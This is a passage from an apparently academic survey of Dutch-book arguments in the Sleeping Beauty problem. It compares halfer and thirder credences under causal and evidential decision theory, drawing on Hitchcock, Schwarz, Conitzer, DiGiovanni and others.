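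On a third method, Beauty should choose her odds using the credences she would have if she knew it was Monday, and weigh a possible win against a loss of $2 over the week. The odds matter only if it is Monday, because if it is Tuesday, the coin landed tails and she loses her $1 whatever odds she has agreed to. The table shows the gain per $1 staked that each position requires.

| | Thirder | Lewisian halfer | Double halfer |
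|---|---|---|---|
| Each awakening, counting the whole week | $4 | $2 | $2 |
| Each awakening, counting only what the bet causes | $2 | $1 | $1 |
| Each awakening, choosing as if it were Monday | $2 | $1 | $2 |
| After learning that it is Monday | $1 | $0.50 | $1 |

Double halfers get the right odds both before and after they learn the day, provided they reject causal decision theory (CDT). Lewisian halfers get the wrong odds once they learn it is Monday. Thirders can get 2 to 1 at each awakening by adopting CDT, but Yamada argues that they then lose their best reason for thinking 2 to 1 correct. Both the count over many weeks and Hitchcock's Dutch book add up the results of several decisions, none of which causes the others. Causal decision theorists dismiss such foreseeable but uncaused losses in Newcomb's problem, so they can't appeal to these losses here. A thirder who follows CDT avoids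 the Dutch book, but she can't use this to justify her bets or to criticize a halfer who follows CDT for losing money over the week.

The disagreement between the first and third methods, which Yamada counts as a further problem for thirders, is less serious. Both methods count Tuesday's loss against Monday's bet, and a thirder who follows CDT rejects both for that reason. Only a thirder who follows EDT has to explain why they disagree. The case for double halfing therefore depends on first rejecting CDT. Yamada rejects it, and grants that double halfers still have to defend their departure from conditionalization.

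Hitchcock, like Ramsey, can answer that the loss matters only because it reveals that a halfer values her bets inconsistently. This reply has some merit. On Sunday, even a causal decision theorist can see that buying the waking tickets in Hitchcock's book has an expected cost of $5, and she would pay up to $5 for a device that stopped her from buying them. Yet if she is a halfer, she finds each ticket fair when she wakes. A thirder who follows CDT avoids this inconsistency because her waking valuation of a bet is always two thirds of its Sunday value. Yamada therefore goes too far in treating the week's total as irrelevant to a causal decision theorist. It matters to her on Sunday, when one decision could still settle both purchases.

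But it is doubtful that the halfer has valued the same thing twice. On Sunday she values two purchases together, whereas on waking she values one and takes the other as given. The woman who paid $1.20 for two tickets together worth exactly $1 could not offer this defence. Whether it succeeds depends on what a causal decision theorist should say about similar conflicts in other cases.

### Losing to one's twin

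Schwarz described such a clash in the 2008 blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*. Two boxes each contain $60 if a fair coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. A player has one box and another person has the other. If the player opens her box, she keeps the $60 if it is there and pays $40 if the box is empty. She also pays $40 if the other person opens an empty box. The table shows her expected gain.

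| | Other person opens | Other person doesn't open |
|---|---|---|
| Player opens | −$10 | +$10 |
| Player doesn't open | −$20 | $0 |

Opening is $10 better whatever the other person does. If the other person is the player's clone and will almost certainly choose as she does, a player who follows EDT leaves the box shut, since opening it is a sign that both will open. A player who follows CDT opens it, because she can't control her clone. Beforehand, she can pay $65 for a ticket that pays $140 if the boxes are empty, which is a good bet for anyone with a credence of 1/2 that they are. If both clones then open their boxes, she loses $5 whether the coin lands heads (60 − 65 = −5) or tails (−80 + 75 = −5).

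Beauty faces the same payoffs if the bookmaker offers her a $40 ticket at each awakening that pays $100 on heads. Schwarz concludes that a halfer who follows CDT can be exploited without being irrational, because declining now would only worsen her expected result, given that she buys on the other day. In the box game, a player who follows EDT gains $5 on average, but Schwarz compares this with Newcomb's problem. She does better because her partner keeps the box shut, and a player who follows CDT would gain $15 on average with the same partner.

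A commenter objected that twins are two people, whereas Beauty loses her own money both times. Schwarz replied that this makes no difference as long as the payoffs are the same. The commenter eventually agreed that the payoffs are the same but still rejected CDT, saying that on Sunday Beauty would be crazy to choose betting at every awakening over never betting.

The game is a serious problem for deriving 1/3 from Hitchcock's book. Nobody disputes that the player's credence in heads should be 1/2. If she lowered it to 1/3 before deciding whether to open the box, opening would be worth (1/3)(60) + (2/3)(−40), or about −$6.67, so she would leave it closed and avoid the loss. But it would be absurd to recommend that she lower her credence for this reason. A thirder can answer that Beauty has other reasons to lower hers, such as Elga's argument, but then those reasons support 1/3 and the book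 adds little.

Schwarz (2025) is less defiant, granting that the Dutch books against halfers who follow CDT reveal a departure from ideal rationality, but arguing that Beauty's memory loss forces it on her. Schwarz adds that thirders can be Dutch-booked too. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that gains her $8 on heads and loses her $7 on tails. At each awakening she may say "deal". If the coin landed heads, saying it loses her $9. If it landed tails, she gains $6 in total, and only if she says it on both days. A thirder who says "deal" whenever she wakes loses $1 either way.

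A thirder who follows CDT values saying "deal" at (1/3)(−9) + (2/3)(6q) = 4q − 3, where q is her credence that she says it on the other day, given tails. She should say it if q is above 3/4. A thirder who follows EDT values it at +$1 and also says it, but a halfer declines under either theory. A thirder's safety therefore depends on how the bookmaker settles the bets, as Halpern's version had suggested. This is consistent with Briggs's theorem, which concerns bets that each pay out separately. The loss is not inevitable for a thirder who follows CDT, because if she is confident that she stays silent on the other day, CDT recommends staying silent now. Causal decision theorists disagree about whether she may settle on silence.

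### Zhang's case against causal decision theory

Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, argues that CDT is the wrong theory for this problem. Zhang concludes that Beauty should follow EDT and be a halfer, since thirders who follow EDT lose to Briggs's book. Zhang's first objection to CDT is that it suits cases like Newcomb's problem, in which the other relevant facts are already fixed, whereas on Monday Beauty's Tuesday decision still lies ahead, and both halfers and thirders think it more likely to be Monday than Tuesday. But CDT concerns what a choice causes, and people can no more control some future events than past ones. The drug prevents Beauty's Monday choice from influencing her Tuesday choice through memory.

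Zhang also points out that a halfer who follows CDT expects to lose whether or not she buys the waking ticket, if she is confident that she buys on the other day. A rational person would refuse to enter such a situation, or would ask the researchers to stop the experiment when she first heard of the ticket, so there is no sure loss. This seems to help CDT more than it hurts it, because leaving would cause Beauty to avoid the loss, which gives a causal decision theorist reason to leave if she can. The victim of any Dutch book could also walk away, but the book is meant to test how she values the bets if she stays.

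Zhang's third objection uses a case in which tails brings 100 awakenings. A halfer who follows CDT still finds each of Hitchcock's waking tickets fair, although on tails she now loses $1,000 on them. Zhang thinks that losses this large would shake her confidence in CDT, whereas a halfer who follows EDT can refuse the tickets. The example makes the loss larger, but it is the same kind of loss as before, and someone who opens the box against her clone has already accepted it. Zhang adds that with so many awakenings Beauty is more likely to choose differently on different days, which should suit CDT. This misdescribes CDT, because a causal decision theorist can be certain that she will choose the same way every time, as Briggs assumes, and still deny that one choice causes another.

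Even if these objections succeeded, Zhang's recommended position would still be vulnerable to a Dutch book. Zhang accepts Lewis's credence of 2/3 in heads once Beauty learns that it is Monday, but does not discuss Draper and Pust's Dutch book, which exploits that credence under both EDT and CDT. A double halfer would escape it, but Zhang also rejects double halfing. Zhang does not answer Conitzer's Dutch book against evidential decision theorists either, although the paper cites the article that presents it.

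## Dutch books against the decision theories themselves

Briggs's theorem implies that double halfing is the only safe position for people who follow EDT, but the theorem holds only if Beauty has the same information whenever she wakes. Conitzer describes a case in which her information varies and anyone who follows EDT is certain to lose money, whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

In Conitzer's case, Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she has forgotten Monday. Two fair coins decide the colours of her rooms. Coin 1 makes Monday's room white or black. Coin 2 makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour, so black after white and white after black. Each of the four possible colour sequences has a probability of 1/4.

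On Sunday, Beauty pays $20 for a ticket that pays $42 if coin 2 shows grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, the bookmaker offers her a $24 ticket that pays $33 if coin 2 shows "opposite". The bookmaker makes no offer in a grey room.

| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday ticket | +$22 | −$20 | −$20 | +$22 |
| Monday ticket | −$24 | +$9 | +$9 | −$24 |
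| Tuesday ticket | no bet | +$9 | +$9 | no bet |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

The bookmaker only needs to see the colour of the room, which Beauty sees too, so the book meets the no-extra-information requirement.

Suppose she wakes in a white room. She can exclude the sequence black-grey, and each of the other three contains exactly one white room. A thirder weights each sequence by its number of white awakenings, so the three get equal weight. A halfer drops the excluded sequence and keeps the others equally likely. Both therefore have a credence of 1/3 in each remaining sequence, and of 2/3 that coin 2 shows "opposite".

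This agreement depends on the grey room. If Beauty slept through Tuesday instead, some halfers would want a rule that kept her credence in each side of coin 2 at 1/2. Conitzer tests one such rule, which treats her present awakening as a random draw from all her awakenings, and finds that it also gives 1/3 when the grey room is included, because she then wakes twice in every sequence. A halfer could still get 1/2 by leaving grey awakenings out of the draw. But the only apparent reason to leave them out is that she is offered no bet in the grey room, and her credences should not depend on which bets are available.

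The Sunday ticket has an expected gain of $1, so Beauty buys it under either decision theory. If she follows CDT, she values the ticket in the white room at (2/3)(9) − (1/3)(24) = −$2 and declines. If she follows EDT, she notices that white and black are symmetrical in every respect that matters, so buying in a white room is strong evidence that she also buys in a black one. She then expects to gain $9 twice if coin 2 shows "opposite", and values the ticket at

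(2/3)(18) − (1/3)(24) = +$4

She buys it in both rooms and loses $2 overall.

### Counting a linked choice twice

The waking tickets have a Sunday value of (1/2)(18) − (1/2)(24) = −$3. Conitzer explains that they still look attractive in a white room because Beauty judges her black-room purchases from a biased sample. Three of the four sequences include a black room, and buying there gains $9 in two of them and loses $24 in black-grey. Seeing white walls rules out black-grey, so she counts the gains from the linked purchase but none of the losses.

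This also explains why double halfing protected her before. A thirder who follows CDT considers it a mistake to count every linked awakening in the payoff, and a mistake to leave the number of indistinguishable awakenings out of the credence. In the original problem the linked awakenings are the indistinguishable ones, so the two mistakes cancel. White and black awakenings, however, are linked but easy to tell apart. Each sequence has at most one white room, so a halfer's credences contain no mistake to offset the one in her decision theory.

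Someone who follows EDT may deny that counting linked choices is a mistake. She could also try to escape the Dutch book by treating her choices in white and black rooms as unconnected. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) builds this restriction into its version of EDT, which links only choices made with the same information. This definition is convenient for analysing games with forgetful players, but it gives Beauty no reason to believe that her own choices in the two kinds of room are unconnected.

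Conitzer finds the restriction implausible. If we see Kim being kind to a person on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know of a relevant difference, such as poor hearing in her right ear. A brain scan might have shown Beauty that separate parts of her brain decide in white and black rooms, which would make the choices unconnected. But it might equally have shown that colour has no influence on her decisions, and one such case is enough for the Dutch book to succeed.

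The link does not have to be perfect either. Suppose that buying in a white room raises her credence that she buys in a black one by r. The ticket is then worth

(2/3)(9 + 9r) − (1/3)(24) = 6r − 2

which is positive whenever r is above 1/3. CDT in effect sets r to zero.

### Two Beauties and three hats

To test whether the memory loss causes the trouble, Conitzer replaces Beauty with two people, White and Black, who share a bank account and both want to maximize it. With probability 1/4 only White wakes, with probability 1/4 only Black wakes, and with probability 1/2 both wake, in separate rooms. Neither forgets anything, but they can't communicate. Each buys half of the Sunday ticket, and whoever wakes can buy a $24 ticket that pays $33 if both are awake. On waking, each has credence 2/3 that the other is awake. If they are psychological twins who follow EDT, each values the ticket at +$4,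 as before, and the account loses $2 in every case.

Conitzer is less certain that a group's sure loss shows irrationality. Rational players in a prisoner's dilemma also lose out as a group, although their goals differ, while White and Black share the same goal. The bookmaker also knows more than either of them alone, but assigning a separate bookmaker to each Beauty, with a joint account for the two bookmakers, would remove that advantage.

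*The Puzzle of the Hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz 2010) gives another reason for caution about groups. Three players each receive a white or a black hat at random in the dark. The probability that the colours are mixed is 3/4, so the group pays $3 for a ticket that pays $4 if they are. When the lights come on, each player sees only the other two hats. At least one player sees two hats of the same colour, and her credence in mixed colours falls to 1/2. The bookmaker then offers to buy one such ticket for $2. If a player sells it, the group loses $1 whatever colours the hats are.

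Yet a player who cares about the group's total should not offer to sell. Suppose the other two will offer whenever they see a matching pair. If the colours are mixed, she is the only one who sees a pair, so keeping quiet saves the group $2. If all the hats match, the others will make the sale without her. Keeping quiet therefore raises the group's expected gain from the sale from $0 to $1. Bovens and Rabinowicz conclude that without a prior agreement, the only solution in which all three follow the same rule is that nobody offers. If the bookmaker raises the price to about $2.67, each player should offer with probability about 0.29, and the bookmaker can't rely on a sale.

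The players avoid the loss by treating one another's choices as independent of their own. White and Black could do the same, since each waking ticket has an expected cost of $2 if the other's choice is held fixed. Twins who follow EDT can't reason this way. If the hat players were such twins and had no way to randomize, each would calculate the value of offering at the higher price as (1/2)(−1.33) + (1/2)(2.67), or about +$0.67. All who saw a pair would offer, and the group would be certain to lose 33 cents. So the hats puzzle shows that a group with shared aims can avoid such a Dutch book, but it doesn't help EDT.

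Bovens and Rabinowicz also use the hats case to argue against Bradley and Leitgeb. If everyone who sees a matching pair offers to sell, a player's offer is certain to succeed when the colours are mixed and has only a 1/3 chance when they match. Given that she makes the sale, her credence in mixed colours should be 3/4, which is why $2 is too little. Hallucination has the same feature, because an offer is less likely to be real if the coin landed heads. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, every offer is real, and the coin affects only how many there are. That number affects the value of a single bet only under EDT, so Bradley and Leitgeb either assume EDT or confuse two kinds of dependence.

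### Responses on behalf of EDT

One response is to keep EDT and give up updating. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni 2024) discusses a case of Paul Christiano's that is meant to support this. A bettor has credence 1/2 in a mathematical statement, and then a calculator that is right 99 times in 100 reports that the statement is true. Her credence should now be 0.99, so odds of 99 to 1 seem right. But suppose many copies of her face the same choice, each with her own calculator, and she cares about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 99 percent of the copies see the report she sees, and if it is false, only 1 percent do. Under EDT she multiplies these shares by her updated credences and accepts odds of up to 0.99² to 0.01², or 9,801 to 1.

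Christiano's remedy is for her not to update on the report before she calculates. If she keeps her credence at 1/2 and counts the copies, she gets 99 to 1. Conitzer's Dutch book then fails as well. Beauty assigns 1/4 to each of the four sequences, calculates that buying in every white and black room would give −$3, and declines.

The remedy sounds strange because Beauty has to base her decision on a credence of 1/4 in a sequence without a white room while she is looking at white walls. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) suggest in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, when discussing predictors, that an agent could perhaps treat anything certain to act as she does as an exact copy of herself. If Beauty thought of her white-room and black-room selves this way, the colour of the walls would not tell her which of them she was for the purpose of deciding,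 and the remedy might seem less strange. Treating them as copies looks more like a rule for choosing than an account of what she believes.

DiGiovanni prefers to keep both EDT and updating, and to deny that the sure loss matters. If Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, EDT recommends that she rule out the losing combination. If she can't, on waking she has new evidence and a new decision, and no reason to choose as if it were still Sunday. This defence is coherent, but it works equally well for CDT. A halfer who follows CDT can say the same about Hitchcock's book, and Schwarz said something close to it in 2008.

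DiGiovanni's other objection is harder to dismiss. If Beauty must be a halfer under EDT and a thirder under CDT, then someone undecided between the theories would have to adjust her credence about a coin to fit her doubts about how to act. It seems that no other beliefs should work this way. Halfing also protects Beauty only if the choices are linked tightly enough. DiGiovanni imagines ten people and a fair coin. If it lands heads, one of them at random gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone in red may accept a bet that gains, say, $3 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Suppose a halfer in red refuses to update on her jacket. She also ignores the others, either because she is unsure they will choose as she does or because she doesn't care about their money. She values the bet at (1/2)(3) − (1/2)(1) = +$1. Before the jackets were handed out, she would have valued a plan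 to accept at (1/2)(1/10)(3) − (1/2)(1) = −$0.35. The values differ because, once she has the jacket, she leaves out how much less likely she was to get it on heads.

Conitzer allows that EDT might survive in a restricted form. The Dutch book applies where a choice is evidence about other, similar choices, not where it is evidence about something else, such as a brain lesion or a predictor's decision. But Conitzer doubts that anyone can draw this boundary coherently.

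### Books against causal decision theory

A thirder who follows CDT declines the tickets in Conitzer's coloured rooms, and none of this is a problem for her. However, *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (Korzukhin 2020) gives a Dutch book against her in a generalized version of the problem. Korzukhin combines it with Briggs's book against thirders who follow EDT to argue for halfing, and with Hitchcock's book against halfers who follow CDT to argue against CDT. The paper's diagnosis is that under CDT, outcomes the agent knows to be impossible can still influence her decision. Hitchcock's halfer seems to be an example. When she evaluates declining a ticket, she may suppose that she still buys one on the other day, although she is certain that she chooses the same way on both.

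If Korzukhin's Dutch book works, it is a stronger argument against CDT than for halfing. Thirders would be vulnerable under both theories, but Conitzer's book works against halfers who follow EDT, and Hitchcock's works against those who follow CDT. No combination of credence and decision theory would then be safe in every version of the problem, so halfing couldn't be established by elimination.

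CDT also has trouble in cases without memory loss or disputed credences. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each to a buyer, who may take one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right with probability 0.75, so a box the buyer takes contains money only a quarter of the time, and buying it has an expected value of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

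A buyer who follows CDT takes a box anyway. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his credences that the seller predicted he would take box 1, box 2 or neither. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These sum to at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more. Buying that box seems to offer an expected profit of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, although once he has paid, he expects it to be empty.

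To turn this into a Dutch book, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday, schedules the sale for Tuesday, and on Monday offers to cancel it for 20 cents. The buyer can foresee that he would otherwise buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He has lost 20 cents for certain, when he could have kept his money by refusing both offers. The seller does not need secret information, because a third party could make the prediction and fill the boxes.

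The buyer's best hope is to be unpredictable, but a seller who predicts his choice even slightly better than chance can exploit him. If she is right 60 percent of the time, she can profit by putting any amount between $2 and $2.50 in the boxes. He could choose by tossing a coin, but a seller who sees him do it could empty both boxes, and then under CDT he should not toss.

Defenders of CDT can also point out that EDT leads people to change their minds over time. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, someone who follows EDT would pay beforehand to commit herself to taking one box, but would take both once she saw the contents. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that something has changed in that case, because she has seen inside the boxes. Nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday that could explain the buyer's change of mind. This difference seems real, and it makes the Dutch book harder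 to excuse than Hitchcock's, where a halfer can at least point to the drug as an explanation.

### Choosing a whole plan

Beauty could avoid all the books aimed at her by choosing the complete betting plan with the highest expected value as judged on Sunday and then following it, since not betting at all is better than any plan that is sure to lose. In Conitzer's coloured rooms, her best plan is to buy the Sunday ticket and decline the others, for an expected gain of $1. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that planning ahead similarly helps the hat players. At the higher price, the group's expected gain from the sale is 33 cents if the players agree beforehand that only one named player may sell, and about 14 cents if each offers with the recommended probability. If all who see a pair offer, the group expects to lose 33 cents.

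It is less clear when such a plan should be made. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of CDT on which people should follow the plan they would have committed to before their first decision. The buyer of boxes then refuses to pay the 20 cents. But suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On this version she should take one box, because her first decision came before the scan. Without the peppermint decision she should take both, but such a trivial choice should not affect how many boxes she takes. It is also unclear how the rule applies if the buyer's wife, who shares his account, makes Monday's decision for him.

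Beauty's case is easier because Sunday is a natural time to plan, and she may not even need to think about the plan when she wakes. In additive games, each choice adds its own gain or loss and affects neither her later information nor the number of awakenings. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves that a thirder who follows CDT always maximizes her Sunday value in these games, while a halfer who follows CDT sometimes fails to. Unlike Briggs's theorem, this result allows her information to vary between awakenings. If Korzukhin's book works, its bets presumably don't form an additive game.

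Outside additive games, good results are a poor guide to credences. Conitzer imagines that Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. If she believes that her other two choices match each other, she expects pressing Right now to earn her $100 more than pressing Left, whichever button she presses the other two times. If she follows CDT, she therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, although she would have received $200 by always pressing Left.

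Conitzer then adds a coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time. Heads leads to the game just described, and on tails she gets $100 for each press of Left. Someone who absurdly believed that tails was 99 percent likely would press Left throughout, and her expected payoff under the true odds would be $201. Someone with the correct credence would press Right, with an expected payoff of $99. Nobody would take the higher payoff as evidence that tails is 99 percent likely.

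Cooper and colleagues nevertheless ask when one can choose credences that make CDT agree with the best plan. In Newcomb's problem, a player might have a credence of 1/2 that she is a simulation the predictor is running to make the prediction. Under CDT, taking one box would then be worth $499,500 more than taking both. Cooper and colleagues prove that suitable credences exist for a wide range of problems if the behaviour of predictors and twins varies smoothly with the agent's policy. Even with these credences, CDT may also permit plans that are not the best. If the behaviour changes abruptly, there are problems in which no reasonable credences make CDT agree with the best plan.

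If Beauty instead chooses her plan directly, her waking credence doesn't affect her choice. She needs only her Sunday credences and the number of times each bet would come up. DiGiovanni makes the same point about EDT, arguing that how an agent updates no longer matters once she chooses plans by their value in advance. Armstrong (2011) proposes a decision theory for such cases that works through linked decisions, and recommends it for the gains it allows without claiming that it is ideal. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) makes Beauty's plans on Sunday and on waking coincide in another way, by changing her goal to maximizing the growth rate of her wealth. No Dutch book can exploit her if she bets this way.

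Beauty's waking credence could still matter to her as a description of what she expects to be true. DiGiovanni thinks beliefs need no further justification from betting, and that someone who faced only one decision in her life and never met a bookmaker would still have reason to form her beliefs carefully. On that view, a thirder and a halfer who follow the same plan still disagree about the coin, and have to settle the question with arguments about evidence, such as Elga's and Lewis's.
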